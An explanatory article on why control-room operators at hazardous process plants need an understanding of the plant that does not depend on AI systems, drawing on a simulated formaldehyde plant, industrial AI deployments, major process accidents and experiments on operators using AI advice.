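# Keeping control-room operators' understanding of a hazardous plant independent of its AI system

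## What operators must know about a plant, and where AI systems now stand between them and it

Refineries, chemical works and offshore oil and gas installations are continuous process plants. Raw material flows in and product flows out day and night, through tanks, pumps, reactors and pipes that often hold flammable or poisonous substances. A few operators supervise the process from a control room, where they see it only through instruments and screens. In the 2020s companies began to add AI systems to these control rooms. Some predict alarms, some recommend actions, and a few move valves themselves. The operators still have to notice when something goes wrong, and because the AI system itself can go wrong, they need knowledge of the plant that doesn't come from it.

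### A methanol tank and the people who run it

Formaldehyde, an ingredient of resins and glues, is made by reacting methanol with air. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kilograms of 30 per cent formaldehyde solution an hour. A pump draws methanol from a storage tank, a heater turns it to vapour, and the vapour mixes with compressed air. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) studies a plant with the same layout, where a heat exchanger brings the mixture to about 200°C before it enters the reactor.

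The tank alone can illustrate most of what operators need to know. Methanol vapour can explode when it mixes with air, so the space above the liquid is filled with nitrogen, which does not burn and keeps the air out. As the pump removes methanol, more nitrogen must flow in to replace it. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure in the tank drops. Storage tanks withstand suction poorly, and the outside air can crush one. A relief valve that opens to prevent this may let in air, which can form an explosive mixture with the vapour.

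Sensors measure the tank's pressure, level and temperature and the flows in and out. The basic control system, meaning the ordinary automatic controls and the operators' screens, compares the pressure reading with a set value and opens or closes the nitrogen valve to keep the pressure at that value. When a reading crosses a limit, an alarm appears on the screen. The simulated plant has 80 alarms of differing priority, along with nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem at hand. An alarm shows only that a reading has crossed its limit, so the operator has to find out why and decide what to do.

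A safety instrumented system backs up these ordinary controls with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. If the tank pressure falls to an even lower limit, this system stops the pump, whatever the basic control system is doing. That protects the tank but starves the reactor, so operators try to correct the problem before the system acts.

According to *How a Plant Simulator can Improve Industrial Safety*, control-room operators work with process diagrams and many trend graphs, while field operators handle the equipment on site and talk frequently with the control room. Some faults need both kinds of operator. In one that Mietkiewicz and colleagues simulate, temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section and nobody can repair it from the control room, so a field operator goes to the equipment while the control-room operator keeps the reactor from overheating.

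### Situation awareness, and what makes it independent

Plant state means the actual pressures, temperatures, levels, flows and equipment positions in the process, and how they are changing. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of that state. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

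Suppose the tank's main nitrogen supply fails. Perception is seeing that the pressure is falling, that no nitrogen is flowing although its valve is open, and that the pump is still running. Understanding is working out the cause from those readings together. An open valve with no flow points to the supply, whereas a shut valve would point to the pressure controller. The operator needs to know which has failed because the remedies differ. In the simulated plant, if the controller fails, the operator adjusts the nitrogen flow by hand. If the supply fails, the operator must switch to a backup and, because the backup starts slowly, also slow the pump to gain time.

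Anticipation is a matter of how much time there is. With no nitrogen coming in, the gas already in the tank expands into the space that the methanol leaves, and the pressure falls at a rate of roughly

p × Q / V

where p is the absolute pressure in the tank, Q the volume of methanol pumped out per hour and V the volume of gas above the liquid. By the chemistry of the reaction, the simulated plant needs at least 4 cubic metres of methanol an hour. Take a tank at about atmospheric pressure, 1,000 millibar, with 100 cubic metres of gas in it (an assumed figure). The pressure then falls by 40 millibar an hour. If the safety instrumented system will stop the pump after a drop of 10 millibar, the operator has 15 minutes. In a nearly full tank with only 20 cubic metres of gas, the operator has three. Halving the pump rate doubles either time. An operator who is wrong about the level will therefore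 be badly wrong about the time available, even with a perfect pressure gauge.

Independent awareness is an understanding of the plant's state based on evidence that would still be right if the AI system were wrong. An operator who believes the nitrogen has failed because an AI panel displays "nitrogen failure" may well be correct, but does not have independent awareness. An operator who has seen the pressure and flow on the instruments does, as does one who has asked a field operator to read the gauge at the tank. Independent awareness depends on the source of the evidence, so operators can still use AI, and an AI warning may prompt them to check the gauge.

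DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses and certifies industrial technology, identified this need in 2024 in connection with its work for Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator. Markussen (2024), in a conference talk that October titled *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry*, listed "Operators' situational awareness independent from AI system" among the conclusions. DNV finished its full report for Havtil in Norwegian later that month, and an English version followed in December. In that report, *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) call for a way to detect unsafe conditions that does not depend on the system containing the AI, since that system may raise no alarm in a situation it was not trained for. They also caution that process readings are not necessarily independent evidence, because a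 software fault or bad data can mislead the AI system and the operator at once.

### Four places where AI enters

An AI system can come between the operator and the plant by handling measurements or alarms, by recommending or choosing an action, or by moving the controls. One product may do several of these. A system that predicts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the action to the operator is called advisory AI.

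**Estimating a measurement.** Some quantities are slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly, so a model, called a soft sensor, calculates them from other readings. Plants used simpler statistical versions long before the current wave of AI. Suppose the methanol tank's level gauge is out of service and a model estimates the level from delivery records and the flow through the pump. The estimate looks like any other reading on the screen, but it is only what the level should be if the model's assumptions hold. If one delivery was never recorded, the displayed level stays low while the tank is nearly full, and an operator who expects to have 15 minutes after a nitrogen failure has only three. A leak would be worse, because the escaping methanol passes through neither the delivery meter nor the pump, so the model would not account for it.

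**Filtering or predicting alarms.** In a plant with 80 alarms, where irrelevant ones keep sounding, filtering can reduce the number operators have to deal with. But operators cannot see which alarms the filter has held back. If it wrongly suppresses the tank's low-pressure alarm, the alarm list looks the same as it would if the pressure were normal.

Alarm prediction has become a commercial product. Honeywell (2026), an American maker of control systems, launched its Experion Operations Assistant on 19 March 2026 after pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. The assistant, which runs as part of Honeywell's control system, Experion PKS, uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse a site's historical data and live readings and warn operators of trouble ahead. According to the company, predictions in the pilots came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm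 would have occurred. Honeywell (2025) had earlier reported an average of 12 minutes, based on five forecast events, from the pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. That pilot covered a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue.

These are the vendor's figures, and neither announcement reports how many predictions proved false or how many alarms arrived with no prediction, which a plant manager would want to know. Ten minutes' notice could still be very useful for the methanol tank, but the operator may stop following the pressure trend and working out where it leads, which is Endsley's third level.

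**Recommending actions.** An AI system can learn what to recommend from operators' past actions. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* describes one such system, which will search historical data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that returned the process to normal. Such a system would have little basis for a recommendation when a fault has no precedent in those records.

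Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, took another route for the simulated formaldehyde plant. They built a network of probabilities, a dynamic influence diagram, from expert knowledge and the physical equations of the equipment. Given the current readings e, the network calculates the probability P(h|e) of each possible fault h. It then scores every available action a by its expected utility,

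EU(a) = Σ U(a,h) × P(h|e),

where U(a,h) is the value of taking action a when the fault is really h, and the sum runs over all the faults. The action with the highest score becomes the recommendation. A second component, which learns by trial and error to keep the process close to its set values, works out the specific value for the operator to enter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives a 60 per cent probability that the tank's nitrogen supply has failed and a 40 per cent probability that the pressure controller has. If the right remedy scores 100 and the wrong one 0, switching to the backup supply has an expected score of 60 and setting the nitrogen by hand has one of 40. If the screen shows only the higher-scoring remedy, the operator no longer makes the diagnosis. The operator reads an instruction to switch to the backup and may not learn that it has a 40 per cent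 chance of being the wrong remedy.

**Moving the controls.** At its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, the synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials lets an AI system set two valves on a tower that purifies butadiene, a raw material. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional automatic control had never kept the tower's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. This account comes from Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, who spoke at a 2026 conference held by Yokogawa, the system's supplier. Yokogawa also sponsored the article that covered his talk, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

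The engineers first trained the model on a simulator they had built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model set the valves itself for 840 hours without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that the model had been formally adopted, and reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. According to Sakura, the model has now run routinely for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, with no model-related problems. Fixed rules limit what it may do, the ordinary alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain in force, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

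Adjusting the valves every 15 minutes meant that about 96 times a day somebody had to look at the level and judge where it was going. The level is still on the screen, but nobody now has to act on it. In *“A world's first” is now routine*, a customer story from the supplier, Yokogawa, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, and the plant's staff put its reliability at 100 per cent. That rating may be deserved, but when operators trust the AI this much, they would find it hard to tell a wrong move from a clever one.

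All the evidence on the tower comes from the company that uses the system and the company that sells it, and their accounts do not quite agree. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a strength that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story describes a new version starting up in April 2022, after such a shutdown, though the two may refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters to operators because what they have learned about how one version behaves may not hold for the next.

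### How widely plants use AI

The broadest count comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, gathered 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors. Some came from HSE staff and 150 from an anonymous survey, run from August to November 2024 and shared mainly through LinkedIn. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0 per cent, or about 52 cases. This category includes autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and drones as well as industrial processes, and construction, logistics and manufacturing dominate it. A few entries are similar to the methanol tank case, including models that adjust fill-level limits as conditions change and monitor for overpressure. Drafting health and safety documents was more common than any kind of control, at 25.1 per cent.

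The percentages deserve some caution because the researchers sorted the descriptions with software, which was right about 84 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 and left 82 of the 247 cases under "Other". Respondents were also self-selected. The survey shows that British industry already uses AI to control physical equipment, but not what share of hazardous plants do so.

In a 2025 DNV survey of 1,160 companies, cited in Oilfield Technology's *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI*, 60 per cent of respondents said they would use AI-driven applications in their operations in the year ahead, up from 47 per cent in 2024. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* summarises DNV's forecast for the Norwegian petroleum sector, in which AI takes on advisory uses in the short term and control functions such as lifting and well control later. AI was controlling the butadiene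 tower some years earlier than that sequence would suggest, but this was a single tower on land, and its owner chose the task carefully.

Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in safety instrumented systems in the near future, because the standards for safety functions require very strict proof of how their software was developed and tested. Norwegian offshore rules have no comparable requirement for ordinary control functions, and few standards of any kind exist for advisory systems. AI can therefore be introduced most easily in the screens, alarms and advice that operators use to understand the plant.

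## Accidents in which operators had a wrong picture of the plant

Operators lost track of hazardous processes long before control rooms had AI, and official investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting accidents almost minute by minute. Four of the best known happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 and the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. In all four, the control room displayed false information that looked normal, while there were signs of the real trouble elsewhere.

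### A light that showed a command

Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, depended on instruments in the same way as operators at a chemical plant. Water carried heat away from the reactor core, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, maintained that pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

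At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant had a malfunction that Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called "extremely small and unimportant". John Kemeny led the President's Commission that investigated the accident. The Commission found that the relief valve opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when it fell again. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

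A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant's owners had installed the light because the valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the light misled the operators when it stuck open again.

Other readings pointed to a leak. According to BTW Media, an online publication, the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, the sump there was filling, and the cooling water was losing pressure. To recognise the leak, the operators would have had to put these signs together and trust them over the light, which the control room made difficult. The President's Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the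 control panel, and several instruments went off scale.

The operators also drew the wrong conclusion from a working gauge. They had no direct reading of how much water was in the reactor, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer. That level stayed high even as the reactor lost water, because the falling pressure made water in the reactor boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve.

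The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres) a minute to less than 100 (about 380 litres). The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had not done this, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

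The operators stopped the leak after about two hours and 22 minutes by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Nobody died, but the Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and that parts of the fuel may have exceeded 4,000°F (about 2,200°C).

A very similar incident had happened 18 months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level again rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes.

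An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An official at the American nuclear regulator and an engineer at another power company also recognised the danger. Nobody passed the warning on to the companies running the reactors. At Three Mile Island, the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed the block valve.

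### An alarm every two or three seconds

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Milford Haven refinery. Operators kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion and fires injured 26 people but killed nobody.

For much of that time, liquid was flowing into a vessel but could not flow out. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. An operator who believed the screen would have had no reason to think the liquid was trapped.

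Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it would have exposed the problem, but the operators had no easy way to do this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the Texas City accident, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes the Milford Haven control system as a precedent. Each of the system's screens showed one section of the unit in detail, and none showed the whole unit. The system did not calculate a material balance (the difference between what enters a unit and what leaves it), and the operators did not know how to calculate one themselves.

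Alarms took up the operators' remaining attention. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could hardly have read them all, let alone worked out which few mattered. The Health and Safety Executive lists the excessive number of alarms and the lack of overview screens as reasons why the operators' response was less effective. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

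Companies now sell alarm filters and predictors to address this kind of overload. Milford Haven is a good reason to have fewer alarms, but that alone would not have given the operators a view of the whole unit or corrected the valve indication.

### A level reading that fell as the tower filled

At Texas City, by contrast, the operators relied on a single level reading that was wrong, and nothing on their screens clearly contradicted it.

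On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month's shutdown. The tower separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier part. Its level transmitter, which sent the liquid level reading to the control room, covered a span of only 1.5 metres within the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower.

During the night, operators filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent. The written procedure called for 50 per cent, but in earlier startups the level had often dropped sharply, which could cut off the flow of liquid to the furnace and damage the furnace. A reading of 99 per cent should have meant a level of 2.7 metres, but the liquid was at about 4 metres, already above the transmitter's range.

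The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. Liquid flowed in, the furnace heated it, and the valve through which the heavy raffinate should have left stayed shut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later calculated the true levels:

| Time on 23 March | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
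| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The investigators attribute the wrong reading to incorrect calibration. A gradual fall in the level reading looked right to the board operator, who ran the tower from the central control room, because in his experience the level dropped during a startup as liquid moved into the connected pipes and heat exchangers. He did not know that the night shift had already filled them. The operator who filled them had left before the shift change, and the logbook contained only a short, ambiguous note.

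A second high-level alarm, separate from the transmitter, should have sounded during the night when the liquid reached 2.4 metres, but it failed. Nobody noticed, because operators had never learned the level at which it was supposed to sound. The board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A glass gauge on the tower could have shown an outside operator the liquid directly, but it was dirty and had been useless for several years. The board operator knew this and did not ask anyone to look.

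The flow readings gave the operator his best chance of finding the error. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and the control system showed 4,100 leaving. The outgoing figure was also false, since probably nothing was leaving. But even if both figures had been right, the unit would have been gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. An operator who knew that the connected equipment was already full would have had to ask where the extra liquid was going.

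But the two flows were on different screens, and the control system did not subtract one from the other. The startup procedure did not include or explain this calculation. The operator was also running two other units during the startup. By BP's own assessment, running all three units in steady operation would take about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. The one supervisor on duty who knew the unit well left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and nobody with comparable experience replaced him.

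At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen left inside. The operators blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had raised the pressure in earlier startups, so they vented gas and reduced the heat. The board operator, now worried that no heavy raffinate was leaving, began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59 p.m. This liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which made the contents of the tower expand further.

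Liquid spilled over the top of the tower at 1:14 p.m., and the relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a collecting drum with a tall vent stack. The board operator noticed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded and concluded that trapped gas was causing the pressure. For the second time that day, he took an alarm's silence as evidence that the liquid was where it should be. Raffinate poured from the stack, and at 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

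The operators who ran the startup believed the tower's level reading, although others at the refinery had known that the instruments were unreliable. Before the startup, operators reported that the level transmitter and the glass gauge needed repair, and supervisors postponed the transmitter repair until afterwards. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their checks of critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the procedure as if they had finished. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident*, the tower should not have been started with known faults in its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve.

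### A stuck gauge and a disabled backup

Nine months later, a similar overfilling occurred at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. According to the regulators' account, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. The tank could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling.

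The gauge system had three high-level alarms, and control-room supervisors normally waited for them when filling tanks. All three took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none could sound. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded another alarm and automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Technicians could test the switch by moving a lever, which then needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the switch could be out of action after a test.

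By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the cloud and alerted staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m. The alarm started the firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that set off the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

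The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives a flow rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, so about 1,400 cubic metres entered the tank in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity. The 2006 investigators estimated that the tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m. A supervisor who knew the flow rate could have made a similar estimate, and would also have known that the level could not stay constant while so much petrol was flowing in.

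However, people elsewhere controlled that pipeline, and the supervisors had no direct reading of its flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. According to the Competent Authority, the supervisors had one screen for the whole gauging system and could see the full status of only one tank at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. There is also evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank.

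Software could have compared the level with the expected movement of fuel. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, operators entered what a tank was supposed to be doing into the gauge system, and an alarm could warn them if the level did something else. This function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority instead says that such an alarm came with later versions of the system. By either account, the supervisors had no working alarm for a level that stayed still when it should have been rising.

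The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. The supervisors did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. One supervisor had asked for another backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The same contractor maintained the gauges and had installed the existing switch, so the depot depended on one firm's understanding of both.

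### What carries over to plants that use AI

None of these control rooms relied on a modern AI system, so the accidents are only indirect evidence about AI. In each accident, the false indication was plausible. A relief valve normally closes, the level in the Texas City tower normally dropped during a startup, and a tank level can stay constant when no fuel is moving. A blank screen or an impossible number would probably have made somebody check. An AI system's output can be just as plausible when it is wrong, and people may accept it without looking at other evidence, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

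These accidents do not show how often operators have a wrong picture of the plant. Investigators study the errors that operators missed, but many errors that operators catch never lead to an investigation. Investigators also know the outcome when they judge which clues mattered. At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck repeatedly without a disaster, and supervisors knew how to free it, but on the night of the accident they had no dependable way to notice that it had stuck.

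The board operator at Texas City was also reassured because two alarms did not sound. An operator whose AI system predicts alarms could be reassured in the same way when the screen shows no predictions.

An advisory AI adds a danger that these accidents did not involve, because it can give operators a wrong explanation, along with reasons and a recommended action. At Texas City, the instruments gave wrong readings, but the operators came up with the wrong explanation themselves. An AI could also help in such a case. A system that compared the flows into and out of the tower might have warned of overfilling by mid-morning, though simply subtracting one flow from the other could have done the same.

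An AI system trained on the plant's history might have made matters worse. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators had departed from the written procedures in most of the tower's 19 startups in the previous five years, often by heating it too quickly. The AI could have learned from those records that a falling level and a jump in pressure were normal during a startup. Given the same false level reading, it might well have diagnosed overheating and recommended venting gas and reducing the heat, which is what the operators did. They would then have had a second opinion that agreed with their own but relied on the same faulty transmitter.

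## What experiments show about operators who work with automated advice

Psychologists worried about automated control rooms long before anyone put AI in them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person who supervises it. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument, mostly on students working with simulated plants, and some gave participants wrong advice.

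### Bainbridge's argument

According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a process by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions as well as the latest readings. At the methanol tank, the operator might know that the nitrogen valve has had to open unusually far since noon, or that the tank will be nearly empty by evening. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

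Operators who only watch an automatic system have little reason to make such predictions. If it fails and they have to act quickly, they can use only what they can read off the screens in the first few moments. They also need more knowledge than usual, because a takeover normally means something is wrong with the process. Their manual skills may have faded as well.

Telling operators to watch more carefully does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Some plants require operators to write down readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and nobody did at Texas City or Buncefield.

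Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. If the methanol tank slowly leaks nitrogen, the controller opens the valve a little further and keeps the pressure at its set value. Nothing looks wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator adjusting the valve by hand would have noticed that the tank needed more and more nitrogen.

Companies usually automate a decision because a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. The operators at ENEOS Materials who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were in this position.

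Bainbridge also expected people who followed computer advice to react more slowly than people who worked out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking about the process. Her paper is an argument based on the research of its time, and a recent experiment contradicts her prediction about speed.

### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the simulated formaldehyde plant to test how AI advice affects operators' performance and awareness. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, and the majority were taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. Everyone had an alarm list, a production graph and on-screen procedures. Twenty-five participants also had a box of AI recommendations on the screen, and the other 23 worked without it. Each participant dealt with three faults, in the methanol tank's pressure controller, its main nitrogen supply and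 the plant's temperature control.

Several papers report on the same sessions. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the complete data set, which covers 92 people in four groups, two of which worked from paper procedures. The other papers add measurements and observations but do not independently confirm the results.

The AI's network of probabilities chooses between actions by their expected utility, but first it has to detect that something is wrong. It does this by looking for readings that seldom occur together. For readings e1, e2 and so on, the measure of conflict is

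conf(e) = log [ P(e1) × P(e2) × … / P(e1, e2, …) ].

The numerator is the probability the combination would have if the readings were independent of one another, and the denominator is the probability the network assigns to it. If the numerator is larger, the logarithm is positive and the network flags a conflict. It then searches for a fault that would explain the readings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the nitrogen controller is on automatic 90 per cent of the time and that the nitrogen flow is low 10 per cent of the time, mostly when somebody has switched the controller to manual. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9 per cent of the time. If they coincide only 1 per cent of the time, the fraction is 0.09/0.01, or 9, and there is a conflict. Suppose also that a controller fault has a probability of 1 per cent and accounts for nine-tenths of those coincidences.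 Including the fault makes the top of the fraction 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 and the bottom 0.009. The fraction is now 0.1 and its logarithm is negative, so the fault resolves the conflict and the AI reports it.

This method relies on the plant's own instruments. If the flow meter stuck at its normal value just as the nitrogen failed, the controller would be on automatic and the flow would appear normal. Those two readings are consistent, so comparing them would not reveal the failure.

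Once the network has identified a fault, it forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. Its utilities reflect the cost of each bad outcome, such as about $1 million for an explosion in the tank. The network recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The learning component then proposes an exact figure, 5.6 in the researchers' example. The operator sees this figure if it falls within the network's range, and otherwise sees the range.

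When the main nitrogen supply fails, the network's first diagnosis is a failed controller. If the flow is still too low ten seconds later, the diagnosis changes to a failed supply, and the recommended remedy changes with it. The backup supply takes two minutes to start.

### Quicker action, weaker answers

Participants with the AI acted sooner. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give these average times, in seconds, for 21 people in each group:

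| Fault | First control action, without AI | First control action, with AI | Correct adjustment, without AI | Correct adjustment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with advice began to act on both tank faults more than twice as fast as people without it, the opposite of what Bainbridge expected. These differences are too large to put down to chance. The difference in correct adjustments is too large to be chance only for the nitrogen supply. For the temperature fault, the differences in first actions and correct adjustments could both be chance.

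Individual times varied widely around the averages. For the pressure controller, the AI group averaged 107 seconds with a standard deviation of 131, so some participants must have been very slow despite the advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people did not immediately notice the AI's recommendation, which may be one reason for the slow times.

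Acting sooner did not clearly make the plant safer. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better "overall performance" with the AI for the two tank faults, though barely for the nitrogen supply. But they graded participants on how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm compared with one another, which does not measure how many kept the plant safe. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared how often runs ended with air contaminating the tank, a plant shutdown, an overheated reactor or a safe plant, and the two groups were nearly the same. Participants with the AI had the most trouble following its exact values during the temperature fault, which set off many alarms.

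To measure awareness, the researchers asked participants three probe questions during each scenario about what was happening in the plant and what they intended to do. Afterwards, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. The group with the AI scored clearly lower on the probe questions overall. It did worse on monitoring the plant and on intervening, but the difference in planning was small enough to be chance. The self-ratings showed no reliable difference on any of the ten items. If both results are right, people who rely on advice can know less about the plant without feeling less informed.

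However, the two groups were asked the probe questions on different schedules. According to Amazu and colleagues' description of the data, participants without the AI heard the questions at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, while participants with the AI heard them immediately after specific actions. Since participants with the AI usually took their first action within two minutes, some of their questions may have come much earlier, when anyone would have known less. This difference in timing could explain some or all of the gap, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not mention it among their study's limitations.

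Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants who had the AI relied on it too much, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but came to understand the fault. Other observations from the sessions give this interpretation some support. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its recommendations and less at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the detailed diagrams of plant sections. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI made the task simpler. But operators check the tank's pressure and nitrogen flow on those diagrams, so people who opened fewer of them also saw less of the plant.

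Other observations do not fit so well with the idea that reliance alone reduced awareness. Amazu and colleagues found that many people in the AI group preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time. Some tried to follow both at once, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Abbas and colleagues report that participants who acknowledged the AI's recommendations more often tended to do better on the probe questions, not worse. This is only a correlation, and people who watched the plant closely may also have watched the recommendation box closely.

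The published abstracts are a poor guide to these results. Abbas and colleagues list increased situation awareness among the effects of the AI system in their abstract, but in their results section they report that awareness was lower with it. Both papers describe the same people, but someone who read only the abstracts could conclude that one experiment had found a gain in awareness and another a loss.

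### Whether the advice made the work easier

Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI can reduce cognitive workload. Participants rated their workload on six scales, for mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Frustration was lower with the AI, but the other five scales and the combined index did not differ reliably between the groups. If the scales are independent, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of six comparisons will pass the usual test of significance by luck alone.

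The researchers also cite a lower heart rate in the AI group, but that difference was borderline and they had not allowed for differences between individuals. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) made that adjustment in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, using data from 41 of the participants. The difference in heart rate was then well within the range of chance. Skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, did not differ reliably either.

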